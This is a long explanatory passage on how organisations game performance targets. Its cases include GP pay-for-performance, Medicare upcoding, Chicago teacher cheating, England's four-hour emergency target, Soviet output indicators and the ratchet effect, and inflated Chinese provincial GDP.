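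Blood pressure is an intermediate case because doctors can record a reading either in a coded field, which counted towards payment, or in their notes, which didn't. Payment depended on the last coded reading, so a practice with a good reading on file could protect its payment by writing a later bad one in the notes. Once the payments ended, doctors had less reason to code any reading. The recorded decline could therefore reflect worse control, fewer measurements or less coding. Morales and colleagues gave most weight to the treatment and blood sugar results, and concluded that ending the payments had probably done slight harm to care.

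Studies of withdrawing payment are more consistent than their headline results suggest. Practices mostly kept doing the work when they still had an indirect reason to do it. Recorded performance collapsed on measures that practices reported just by ticking a box. When records were reliable and no payment remained, care usually declined, but by much less than the tick-box figures would suggest. It isn't clear that every decline mattered to patients. The scheme had dropped some activities because other care seemed more important, so doing less of them could be a sensible use of time.

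Payments might also leave care worse than it was before by weakening doctors' intrinsic motivation. Ho and colleagues could compare the effects of starting and stopping payments for 14 groups of activities. The median gain three years after payments began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after they ended was 3.9 points. Morales and colleagues cite a separate English scheme that paid for alcohol screening from 2008. It produced no detectable benefit, but screening fell rapidly below its 2008 level when the payments stopped in 2015.

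These comparisons probably exaggerate the problem. Care was already improving when payments began, so researchers credit the scheme only with improvement beyond that trend. Performance was stable when payments ended, so they count the whole decline as a loss. If the earlier improvement would have slowed anyway, the payments raised performance by more than the 1.4 points, and the gap between gain and loss is smaller than it looks. The data would also show the same decline whether staff became less motivated or just stopped recording some of the care they gave.

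There is much less evidence on whether unrewarded care recovers when payments end. If payments had drawn effort away from it, ending them should return some of that effort, as Scotland hoped, but Morales and colleagues had no data on unrewarded care and could not check. In the London borough of Tower Hamlets, local health managers let practices leave the national scheme without losing money and join a local one designed to encourage more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, report that 29 of the 36 practices left, and that the change led to a small but statistically significant reduction in performance on the national scheme's measures. Those measures would miss most of what the local scheme was meant to improve.

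### Hospitals paid by diagnosis

American hospitals offer a cleaner test of how organisations respond to fixed prices. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays a hospital a set amount for each admission, based on the diagnosis group the hospital assigns to the patient. Many conditions have two groups, and Medicare pays more for the one for patients with complications.

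Before 1988, patients qualified for the higher-paying group if they had complications or were at least 70 years old. Medicare then dropped the age rule, so older patients without complications moved to the lower-paying group. Medicare also recalculated the prices, which widened the price gap between the two groups by different amounts for different conditions.

For example, the payment for one condition might rise from $4,000 to $4,500 for patients with a recorded complication and fall from $3,000 to $2,500 for those without one. If patients are divided evenly between the two groups, the average payment is still $3,500, so the hospital has no more reason than before to admit people with this condition or to treat them more intensively. But recording a complication now earns it an extra $2,000 instead of $1,000. For another condition, both payments might rise by $500, which would make each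 patient more profitable without changing the reward for recording a complication. A researcher can therefore separate changes in coding from changes in treatment by comparing conditions.

In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005), Leemore Dafny studied a reform that substantially changed the prices for 43 per cent of Medicare admissions. Hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most (upcoding), and for-profit hospitals did so most strongly. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the diagnoses that had become more profitable, and no sign that they treated those patients more intensively or better.

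Almost the whole response in this case was reclassification, so Medicare paid more for much the same care. The multitask model does not predict this, because it does not treat changing the record as a separate option. Baker's account of distortion fits better, because recoding is like the mechanics' unnecessary repairs but easier to do.

Recorded complications rose more for conditions where the price gap had widened more, so hospitals were evidently paying attention to the prices. Some of the newly recorded complications may still have been real, since a hospital had little reason to write down an older patient's second illness while age alone secured the higher payment. More complete recording could explain part of a general rise, but it less easily explains the difference between conditions.

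### Publishing results without paying for them

In 2002, the US government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes nationwide, covering problems such as pain and pressure sores. Homes weren't paid directly for good scores, but good scores might attract more residents. Susan Feng Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that quality improved in the areas the scores covered and deteriorated in areas they left out. The multitask model predicts this result when tasks compete for the same staff time, and the finding suggests that rewards other than payments can also cause effort substitution.

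Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Gregory Kruse (2009) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, a study of people recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay. On average, quality of care on unreported measures improved after public reporting began. The gains were particularly large in homes that scored well on the reported measures or had greatly improved on them. In low-scoring homes, unreported quality stayed the same or got worse.

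The difference between strong and weak homes may help to reconcile the two studies. A home that responds by hiring a better head nurse will probably improve many kinds of care, including unreported kinds. A home that can't afford one may have to take staff time from unreported care to improve its scores. The change in the national average would then depend on how many homes are in each position and which kinds of unreported care a researcher examines. Strong homes may also have been improving already for other reasons, since neither the homes' quality nor their resources were assigned at random.

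### Twice as much code

Employers now set similar expectations for work done with AI tools. He et al. (2026) studied 802 software developers at a firm with a "2×" mandate for AI. The developers submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes for colleagues to review) as at baseline. The share of requests that the firm accepted into its code stayed flat, as did the share of accepted changes that were later undone.

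Developers could have produced this result by doing twice as much useful work or by splitting each piece of work into two requests. A developer who used to submit one change to a payment page might now submit the new button and the new error message separately. Both would pass review and neither would need to be undone, so the merge and revert rates would look the same whether developers did more work or just split it up.

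The merge and revert rates also do not measure a change's value to the firm's customers, or how hard the code will be to maintain in two years. They leave out work such as helping a new colleague or thinking through a design before anyone writes code. Reviewers facing twice as many requests may read each one less carefully, which could keep the merge rate steady while standards fall. The revert rate includes only faults that somebody notices and chooses to fix by undoing the change.

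None of this shows that the developers were gaming the mandate. AI tools can make writing code much faster, so developers might have submitted far more of it even without a target. A comparison with similar developers who had the same tools but no mandate would help separate the two effects. It would also help to know how the increase was spread across the 802 developers, because an unusual number of people just above twice their own baseline would suggest that they were working to reach the target.

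## Traces of gaming in records

Investigators often can't watch the work, so they have to infer gaming from the records that agents kept. They look for patterns that honest work would rarely produce, such as too many cases just inside a threshold, a rush of activity before a deadline, or identical runs of answers from pupils who should have answered differently.

### Counting the excess

When a reward depends on reaching a threshold, the cases close to it are most worth altering. Suppose an emergency department has to deal with each patient within four hours, or 240 minutes. In the invented records below, the number of patients falls by 50 from each 20-minute band to the next, except near the deadline. An investigator excludes the bands between 201 and 280 minutes, where the target might have affected the counts. She then fits a line through the other bands to estimate how many patients the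 excluded bands would have held without the target.

| Minutes in department | Patients in the records | Patients expected from the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161–180 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 181–200 | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| 201–220 | 420 | 400 | +20 |
| 221–240 | 580 | 350 | +230 |
| 241–260 | 90 | 300 | −210 |
| 261–280 | 210 | 250 | −40 |
| 281–300 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 301–320 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

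There are 250 more patients than expected in the 40 minutes before the deadline and 250 fewer in the 40 minutes after it. This suggests that the target shifted about 250 patients from after the deadline to before it, at least in the records.

Investigators usually have to fit a curve to real records instead of a straight line, and the result depends on the curve's shape and on how wide a gap they leave around the target. Innocent habits can also produce a pile-up. A clerk who rounds times to the nearest half-hour will record many patients at 240 minutes whether or not there is a target, so it helps to compare the records with similar ones from a place without a target.

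The count also doesn't show what happened to the 250 patients. Doctors may have treated them sooner, sent them to a ward early to end the recorded wait, or left them waiting and written down a false time. The table would look the same in each case, even though patients benefit from faster treatment and not from a false time on a form.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, used a version of this method to look for teachers and administrators who falsified test results. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in the third to seventh grades gave in reading and maths tests between 1993 and 2000. The data covered more than 40,000 classrooms, counting each year separately.

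Cheating should affect a class's scores over time. If a teacher corrects her pupils' answers, their scores jump, but the pupils know no more than before, so they make little progress or fall back the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against all others on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores about 1.71, while a class in the middle both years scores 0.5.

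Cheating should also leave marks on the answer sheets, because the quickest method is to change many pupils' answers to the same run of questions. Jacob and Levitt looked for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance, given each pupil's background and other scores. Fifteen pupils in a weak class all getting the last five questions right is much stranger than ten bright pupils all getting the first five right, since the first questions are usually easy. Jacob and Levitt also measured how alike the answers in a class were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in particular questions, and whether pupils were missing easy questions while getting hard ones right.

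Unusual score changes and suspiciously similar answers can both arise without cheating. A gifted teacher may produce a large gain that fades a little, and a class that has spent weeks on fractions will give similar answers about fractions. Jacob and Levitt found that the two signs were only weakly related across most classrooms. The share of classrooms with extreme score changes rose steeply only among those with the most suspicious answers. They used the weak relationship in the more ordinary classrooms to predict how many of this group would have extreme score changes without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. Depending on the cut-offs, they estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of classrooms on any given test, and in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent on at least one of the four tests in a year. Their summary figure is a minimum of 4 to 5 per cent.

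They call it a minimum because the method misses a lot of cheating. When they altered answer sheets themselves, changing three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught only 4 per cent of cases. With six answers changed for half the class, it still caught fewer than 60 per cent. A simulated good teacher who raised scores by as much as the six-answer changes did was wrongly suspected 2 per cent of the time. The estimate also leaves out teachers who filled in blank answers at the end of a test, which was apparently common, because a teacher could claim to have told the class to guess "C" whenever time ran out.

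In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method. They used that year's results to choose over 100 classrooms, whose pupils sat another test a few weeks later under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows average gains in reading since spring 2001.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
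| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | no retest |

This is unusually strong evidence for a statistical method, because Jacob and Levitt identified the suspected classrooms before seeing the retest results. Classrooms that had looked equally impressive on paper had quite different results once nobody could tamper with the answer sheets. The maths results were a little less clear. The gain in the most suspicious classrooms fell from 30.0 to 19.3, still somewhat above the citywide average of 16.9, so some of those pupils had probably learned more than usual.

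Cheating also increased when the stakes rose. From 1996 Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon began to hold back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, one of these policies raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, against an overall rate of 1.1 per cent. Classrooms with strong pupils, which were at little risk under either policy, showed no significant change. The city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during these years, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

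Even a complete count of altered answer sheets would not measure the harm done by altering them. A child with a falsely high score might miss out on extra help, for example. *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?* points out that earlier research had concentrated on detecting and deterring manipulation, and that nobody had measured its effect on pupils' later performance.

### Pupils just below the line

Schools can also respond to a threshold by teaching some pupils more than others. Under Chicago's probation rule, a school with 14 of its 100 pupils at the national norm could reach the required 15 per cent by raising one more pupil to the norm. It gained nothing under the rule by raising its weakest reader from the 5th percentile to the 20th, or its best from the 80th to the 95th.

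Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, looked for signs of this by comparing how scores changed for pupils of different ability under the 1996 reform and under the federal No Child Left Behind law, which brought in a similar system a few years later. Pupils in the middle of the range gained in reading and maths. The least academically advantaged pupils did not score higher in either subject, and the evidence of gains among the most advantaged was mixed.

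Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of a proficiency standard determines how teachers divide their time between pupils of different ability. They did not observe lessons, so they infer this from test scores. But middling pupils might have benefited more than others from the same teaching if, for example, new materials suited them better. A lack of improvement among the weakest pupils is also not a decline, so the results fit a school that added help for pupils near the standard at least as well as one that took help away from everyone else.

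In an earlier version of their paper, Jacob and Levitt report that teachers cheated most often for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, just below the norm that counted for probation. Teachers who falsified answers and teachers who gave extra lessons therefore seem to have focused on broadly similar pupils.

### Rushes before a deadline

Investigators look for manipulated timing by comparing activity just before the end of a reward period with activity just after it. Seasonal changes in business can also cause a difference. If every company closed its accounts in December, nobody could tell a rush to meet sales quotas from a rush before Christmas. But companies close their accounts in different months, and Paul Oyer used this in a 1998 study of salespeople and executives across a range of industries. He found that sales tended to rise towards the end of a company's own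 financial year and dip at the start of the next.

In a 2014 study of business software sales, which Ederer and colleagues cite alongside Oyer's, Ian Larkin examined prices as well as dates. He found that salespeople gave larger discounts when closing a deal in the current quarter would earn them more commission.

The prices matter because dates alone give little indication of cost. If a customer signs in December instead of January at the same price, the software company loses almost nothing. If the salesperson gets the signature by cutting the price from £100,000 to £80,000, the company may have paid £20,000 to bring the sale forward by a month. But the discount isn't always wasted, because some customers might otherwise have bought from a competitor.

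In the United States, agencies that ran job training for the government could influence when and how their results were reported. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied agencies that reported outcomes strategically to maximise their awards. For example, an agency that can choose when to report on a trainee might report immediately if the trainee has a job and wait if not.

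Courty and Marschke tested whether this was only an accounting trick or whether it also took staff time and other resources away from training. If staff merely choose a convenient date, the government pays an undeserved award but trainees are no worse off, whereas trainees are harmed if staff manage dates instead of helping them find work. Using records from the late 1980s, they found that the behaviour had a negative effect on the organisation's true goal. They could show this, rather than just a rush before a deadline, only because they could assess that goal separately from the reported results.

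In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke also propose a test that doesn't require a threshold or a deadline. They compare how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after it is rewarded, and infer gaming if the correlation falls. For example, before any award was offered, agencies with more trainees in work at the end of a course might also have had higher-earning trainees a year later. If that correlation weakens once end-of-course employment earns an award, some agencies have probably found ways to raise employment that do little for trainees. Data from a public sector organisation were consistent with gaming.

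This test can mislead, because a correlation can also fall when everyone improves. If the share of trainees in work once ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across agencies and now ranges from 75 to 80 per cent, the remaining differences will be mostly luck, and the measure will predict later earnings poorly even if every job is real. An investigator should therefore also check whether results on the true goal have improved.

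### Ambulances and the eight-minute mark

English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 2006 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described services whose records showed a spike of responses just inside eight minutes and very few just outside. Crews can't control traffic and distance well enough to keep arriving seconds before the limit. A real improvement should shift the whole distribution of response times, so a sharp drop at eight minutes is more likely to come from altered records.

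Staff in an emergency department have more control over when a patient leaves, so a cluster of patients leaving just before a deadline may mean that staff timed departures to meet it.

### The four-hour target in emergency departments

From 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. The target fell to 95 per cent in late 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in any week also paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Computer screens warned staff when a patient was nearing the four-hour limit.

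Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving rose sharply just before four hours, a spike absent from the records of a large American hospital. Gruber and colleagues grouped the waits into ten-minute bands, set aside those between 180 and 400 minutes, and fitted a curve to the rest. They chose the upper limit so that the excess of patients above the curve before four hours equalled the shortfall below it afterwards. They estimated that the target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for patients in that range, and by 59 minutes for those whose waits it brought under four hours.

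These gains are real only if the recorded times are true, and Gruber and colleagues give several reasons to think that most of them were. One is that waits recorded to the minute ended in each digit about as often as would be expected. Staff who habitually wrote "three hours fifty-nine" would have produced too many nines. By this test, fewer than 1 per cent of records were likely to be wrong, although it could miss a clerk who varied the false times. Nearly a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, and could have avoided fines and bad publicity by changing a few more records. This second argument is weaker, because a hospital might falsify as many records as it dared and still fall short.

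The death records are more convincing because they come from the Office for National Statistics, and changing the time on a hospital form doesn't affect whether a patient dies. But simply comparing death rates between patients who left before and after four hours would be misleading, because patients with longer waits tend to be sicker, and the target moved some of them into the group that left on time.

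The invented hospital shows how Gruber and colleagues deal with this. Of the 1,000 patients who left between 201 and 240 minutes, 750 would have done so without the target and 250 would have left later. Suppose that, without the target, 2 per cent of the 750 and 4 per cent of the 250 would have died within 30 days, making 25 deaths. If the hospital only falsified the times, there will still be 25 deaths. If there are 21, faster care may have saved four people. Someone who overlooked the change in the mix of patients would compare the resulting death rate of 2.1 per cent with the usual 2 per cent and conclude that the target had done harm.

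In the real data, the 30-day death rate was about 0.4 percentage points below the adjusted figure, a fall of 14 per cent, which matches the version Gruber and colleagues published in 2023. After a year the reduction had shrunk to about 3 per cent, partly because many more patients had died of all causes by then. Gruber and colleagues calculate that the target prevented 17,800 deaths within 30 days in 2012–13. The Institute for Fiscal Studies used an earlier version of the research in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* to estimate that there were around 15,000 fewer deaths within a year.

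To measure the size of this effect, Gruber and colleagues use patients who still waited more than four hours to estimate how many of those who left on time would have died without the target. If hospitals hurried simpler cases through and left the complicated ones, this estimate would be too high, making the target look more beneficial than it was. The patients moved forward were similar to the others in age and in how many had come by ambulance. Their recorded medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was. Their predicted death rates were no different, but the characteristics behind these predictions explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in deaths. Such a low figure is normal for a rare event, but it means the patients may have differed in ways that doctors could see but that are missing from the records.

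### How gaming and better care went together

The target also changed medical decisions. Hospitals admitted an extra 4.6 of every hundred patients who left the emergency department in the hour before the deadline, an increase of 12 per cent. Across all patients, neither the number of inpatient procedures nor the length of hospital stays rose significantly. Gruber and colleagues conclude that many of the extra admissions put patients in ward beds mainly so that the emergency department could meet its target. This is gaming by most definitions, and the government paid for it because hospitals earn money from admissions. Total spending on these patients over 30 days rose by about 5 per cent.

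The extra admissions might still have saved lives, so Gruber and colleagues compared groups in which admissions and waiting times changed by different amounts. Among patients with more serious diagnoses, waiting times and death rates fell more than among other patients, but admissions rose no more. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions than on quieter days, but waiting times and deaths fell by similar amounts. Both patterns suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, reduced deaths. Deaths also fell most from conditions that need fast treatment, such as strokes, while deaths from cancer did not change significantly. According to a VoxEU column on the research, these patterns are not causal evidence, since serious and minor cases differ in many other ways.

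About half of the time saved came from starting treatment earlier, and nearly all the rest came from patients spending less time under treatment in the emergency department. A shorter stay can itself help a seriously ill patient, because much of the department's work is diagnosing and stabilising people before specialists take over.

Gruber and colleagues estimate the cost at about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming the benefit lasts only one year and brings no later costs. That is well below the $100,000 benchmark often used in the United States and just above the British range of $28,000 to $42,000. A principal who saw only the spike and the placeholder admissions might have abolished the target, and these estimates imply that more patients would then have died.

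The improvement may have lengthened waits for some patients. New arrivals who could expect to stay between three and four hours waited longer when people already in the department were close to the four-hour deadline, which suggests that doctors were switching their attention to those people. Gruber and colleagues found no such effect on patients likely to leave within three hours. Their method depends on this, because it uses those patients' waits to estimate what the rest of the curve would have looked like.

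Their estimates also describe a narrower change than abolishing the target altogether. They compare hospitals facing the four-hour deadline with the same hospitals, staff and computer systems without it. Both sides of the comparison therefore include the reorganised departments and new tracking systems that hospitals had introduced because of the target. The effect of introducing the policy could have been larger or smaller, but it can't be estimated without systematic records of waiting times from before 2004, which don't exist.

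## Targets set for whole economies

In the Soviet Union, output targets governed almost every factory, farm and building site from the end of the 1920s. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, a study of Soviet court and party archives, explains that quotas for food and timber were set by weight or volume, while those for industry, construction and transport were usually set in roubles, at prices the state fixed. A manager's pay and reputation depended on the ratio of output to plan. According to the economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed Soviet emigrants in the 1950s, a factory director who fell one percentage point short of the plan in a month lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and sometimes far more.

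Economists call such measures success indicators, a term they associate with Nove (1958), in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*.

### Two products and one target

Suppose an engineering works has 10,000 machine-hours a month and can make either irrigation pumps or sets of tractor spares. A pump takes 10 hours and has an official price of 300 roubles. A set of spares takes 2 hours and has an official price of 40 roubles. An hour spent on pumps therefore adds 30 roubles to output, and an hour spent on spares adds 20.

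The local farms need 400 pumps and 3,000 sets of spares. Making these would take exactly 10,000 hours and count as 240,000 roubles of output, 11 per cent below the target of 270,000. The manager can reach the target only by moving 3,000 hours from spares to pumps, so he makes 700 pumps and 1,500 sets of spares and collects his bonus. The farms get 300 more pumps than they need and half the spares, so some of their tractors stand idle.

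In a market, farms with idle tractors would offer more for spares. Once a set sold for more than 60 roubles, an hour spent on spares would earn more than an hour spent on pumps, and the works would switch to spares. It would switch sooner if unsold pumps were pushing down their price. But Soviet farms couldn't legally outbid each other for spares, and the official price stayed at 40 roubles until the state next revised its price lists, which could take more than ten years. The surplus pumps counted towards the target whether or not anyone used them. A farm could complain to the ministry in charge of the works, but that ministry had its own output target.

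If the official price of a set of spares had been 60 roubles, the two products would have earned the manager the same per hour, and he could have made whatever the farms needed. But planners had to set a vast number of prices and based them mostly on production costs, which don't show what buyers are short of. Plans also listed the products each factory should make, but total output usually mattered more.

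Managers could sometimes raise prices instead of producing more. If the works redesigned its pump slightly, it could ask for a higher official price, and its output in roubles would rise even if it made no more pumps. A declassified CIA paper describes how this inflation entered the official statistics as growth, especially in machinery, where products are complex and hard to compare. It adds that gross output counted some work twice. The value of a casting, for example, counted once at the foundry and again as part of the finished pump.

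### Satire and the archives

The best-known illustration of these incentives is a cartoon from the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, in which a nail factory meets its target in tonnes by making one gigantic nail. People sometimes retell this as a real event, but the cartoon suggests only that readers recognised the problem. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because their plans were in tonnes. His speech is good evidence that the leadership knew about the problem, but it doesn't establish how common heavy chandeliers were.

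The archives provide firmer evidence, mostly about false reports and poor quality. Harrison used summaries of 59 of the 160 trials for false reporting in 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 in which Communist Party investigators found the accusation proven. Making too many pumps was not a crime of this kind, so these records contain little about it. The evidence on managers' choice of products comes mainly from emigrants and from the censored Soviet press.

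Some of the false reports merely counted the following month's output early. On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its plan for August, but it finished the work only on 15 September. That left too little time for September's plan, which it reported complete on 2 October but finished in mid-October. The regional party helped cover up the delay. The scheme may have been exposed because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew it hadn't earned the prize, began to grumble.

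Other targets led to goods that were barely usable. Cheliabinsk completed more than half of its 1960 housing plan in December. In the last days of the year, local leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished even though they lacked basics such as floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. Repairing the housing added in 1958 cost 16 million roubles.

The most elaborate frauds involved food. In 1960, officials and farm managers in the Ovruch district of Ukraine recorded that farms had sold the state 2,000 tonnes of potatoes and would "store" them until spring. The state paid 340 roubles a tonne. By spring the potatoes were gone, and the farms had to buy them back, on paper, at the retail price of 700 roubles a tonne. The farms had met their delivery plan and the purchasing office had apparently bought and sold 2,000 tonnes, but the farms lost 720,000 roubles and people in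 eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

A buyer who received no potatoes would normally have noticed. These schemes worked because the buyer also had a target, and a false sale could help both sides meet their targets. A second party with a target is therefore a poor check on the first if the same transaction raises both parties' measures.

We can't tell from Harrison's cases how common fraud was. In the party cases that give a figure, managers concealed an average shortfall of 22 per cent of the plan, but investigators probably chose unusually serious cases. Emigrants described small falsifications as routine and large ones as rare. Harrison infers that the authorities missed a huge number of minor frauds, partly by assuming that the ratio of minor to serious offences was similar to the ratio in surveys of misconduct among scientists. The conclusion is plausible, but the number depends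 on comparing two very different groups.

He also cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey. Accounting fraud had affected 6.6 per cent of firms that didn't link senior executives' pay to performance, and 15.5 per cent of firms where performance determined more than half of that pay. These firms differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that strong rewards for reported results can encourage fraud outside a planned economy as well.

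### When cheating does less harm than compliance

In the late 1950s Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union would match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which required deliveries to rise from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Riazan province, made ambitious promises and at first appeared to keep them. Riazan slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. It also counted future deliveries as already made, and some meat circulated between provinces and was counted more than once. The scheme collapsed, and Larionov shot himself.

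Harrison argues that less fraud could have led to a worse outcome. If Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more, he would have come closer to meeting the plan honestly but left fewer animals to provide meat in later years. False reports can therefore do less damage than real effort when the target is harmful. They still did harm, because Khrushchev and his planners based decisions on meat that didn't exist.

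The Riazan affair also casts doubt on an assumption historians have used to make Soviet statistics usable. Nove had suggested a "law of equal cheating": managers exaggerated by about the same amount each year. Reported output would then be too high, but its growth rate would be roughly right. Harrison found that fraud came in waves, with a peak in 1960. He still thinks fraud probably had little effect on long-run growth rates, because output borrowed from the next period reduces that period's figure and the authorities corrected some of the frauds they discovered. Figures for individual years are less reliable.

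### Targets that follow performance

If the engineering works made only pumps, it could report 300,000 roubles of output. The manager stops at 270,000 partly because planners would expect 300,000 the following year, which would leave him no spare capacity for a breakdown or a late delivery. This is the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled it as a trade-off between a reward today and tougher targets later.

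In a simple version of the model, a manager earns a bonus of b for each rouble of output above the target, and loses b for each rouble below it. After each year, the planner adds a share λ of the excess to the next target. If r is the interest rate at which the manager discounts future income, an extra rouble of output is worth

**b × r / (r + λ)**

to him instead of b. Suppose the bonus is 6 kopecks per rouble (a kopeck is a hundredth of a rouble), the planner adds half of any excess, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Producing an extra 1,000 roubles' worth in one year earns the manager 60 roubles. But his target is 500 roubles higher the next year, 250 higher the year after that, and so on, which costs him 30 roubles, then 15, and so on. Those losses are worth 50 roubles today, so he gains only 10. A bonus that looks generous in any one year gives him a sixth of the incentive it appears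 to.

The formula also implies that the ratchet has less effect on a manager who cares little about the future. If he expects to move to another factory next year, he can take the whole 60 roubles and leave his successor with the higher target.

A planner can't easily solve this by promising to leave targets alone. In a model by Laffont and Tirole (1988), the principal revises the scheme after seeing the agent's first-period performance, and the agent knows more than the principal about his own ability. If an able agent performs well, the principal learns his ability and can demand more, so the agent may do better by performing like a less able one. The principal would gain from a binding promise not to use this information, but the model allows only short-term contracts.

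Harrison's records are consistent with managers avoiding conspicuous success. In the 16 cases of false reporting that give a figure, the lowest claim was exactly 100 per cent of the plan and the median was 100.9, although managers earned generous rewards for exceeding the plan. A manager who was making up the figures could have claimed 110 per cent just as easily, but a larger lie would have been easier to detect, so the ratchet isn't the only possible explanation.

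The ratchet also operates in capitalist firms such as Heinz. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* gives the example of a firm that installs new equipment.

Laboratory evidence suggests one reason the ratchet effect might have been strong in Soviet industry. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found that people held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all when there was. A worker with other offers can leave an employer who responds to good work by demanding more, but a Soviet factory answered to a single ministry and had no other to turn to.

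Rising targets don't always discourage effort. *The Ratchet Effect*, a 2024 paper using annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, found strong evidence that firms raised targets after good performance. Yet managers who had done well tended to find their next targets easier, so the paper rejects the ratchet effect for these firms. For example, a manager whose sales rise by 10 per cent because he has found better customers may welcome a target only 5 per cent higher. The tendency to find the next target easier was stronger where firms could make more credible long-term commitments, roughly as the models would predict.

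### Changing the indicator

Soviet planners knew that their indicators caused problems, and repeatedly changed them. An example shows why the problems were hard to fix. Suppose a pump weighs 250 kilograms and contains materials worth 200 roubles, while a set of spares weighs 10 kilograms and contains materials worth 10.

| Measure of output | One hour spent on pumps | One hour spent on spares |
|---|---|---|
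| Weight | 25 kg | 5 kg |
| Number of items | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gross value | 30 roubles | 20 roubles |
| Value minus materials | 10 roubles | 15 roubles |

At a factory that makes pumps and spare parts for farms, a manager with a target in tonnes or gross roubles will favour pumps. If the target is for the number of items, or for the value of output minus the cost of materials, he will favour spares, and may keep making them after every farm has enough. None of these measures depends on how many pumps or spares the farms need.

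In 1959, the government made cost reduction the main basis for managers' bonuses. This gave managers a reason to stop wasting materials, but also to use worse ones. It also made new products less attractive to them, because a product usually costs more to make while workers are still learning how.

The reform of 1965 replaced gross output with sales as a main indicator and gave more weight to profit. In *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, an early account of the reform, the Soviet economist Fedorenko (1967) expected it to make production more efficient. Under the sales indicator, a product that nobody would accept no longer counted. But because of shortages, buyers often accepted whatever they could get, and the state still fixed prices. At those prices, sales would favour the pumps, while profit would favour the spares if wages and other costs per hour were the same for both. The manager's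 choice would depend on how much weight his superiors gave each indicator.

In 1979, planners switched to a version of net output, which left out the cost of materials. This gave factories less reason to choose expensive materials and more reason to choose products for which the official norms allowed a lot of labour.

These reforms may still have done some good, since a new distortion can be smaller than the old one. Their effect is hard to isolate because the whole economy usually changed indicators at about the same time, often along with prices and managers' powers. Soviet shortages also cannot be attributed to the indicators alone. Factories rarely faced bankruptcy, supplies were unreliable, and the leadership gave heavy and military industry priority over consumer goods.

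Defence factories had output plans and fixed prices like civilian ones, but military inspectors worked inside them and could reject faulty goods. Defence products were generally better than civilian ones. This may be because a buyer's power to refuse goods can make up for a poor indicator, but defence factories also had first claim on good materials and skilled workers, which could explain much of the difference.

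### Growth figures from Chinese provinces

China has relied much more on market prices since its reforms began in the late 1970s, but it still sets targets for local officials. Those who meet targets for growth and investment are more likely to be promoted. Local officials also have influence over the people who measure growth. Chen, Chen and colleagues explain in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019) that local statistical offices formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments fund them and decide whom to promote. The bureau knows this creates a bias, so it adjusts the local figures when it calculates national output.

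Since the mid-2000s, the provinces' output has added up to about 5 per cent more than the national figure, which shows the size of the adjustment. The excess is all in industry. In 2007, a survey of only state-owned and larger private firms recorded more industrial output than the national accounts recorded for firms of every size. When output is measured by spending, the excess is in investment. Provinces and the bureau report almost the same consumption, for which officials have no comparable target.

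Chen and colleagues then ask whether the bureau corrects the figures enough. They first compare the growth in value-added tax that the bureau's data imply with the growth in revenue that the tax authority reports. An official can exaggerate a factory's output at no cost to the factory, but tax revenue is harder to invent. This comparison suggests that the bureau's corrections were about right until 2007 or 2008 and too small afterwards. Chen and colleagues estimate that the growth rate from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points below the official one.

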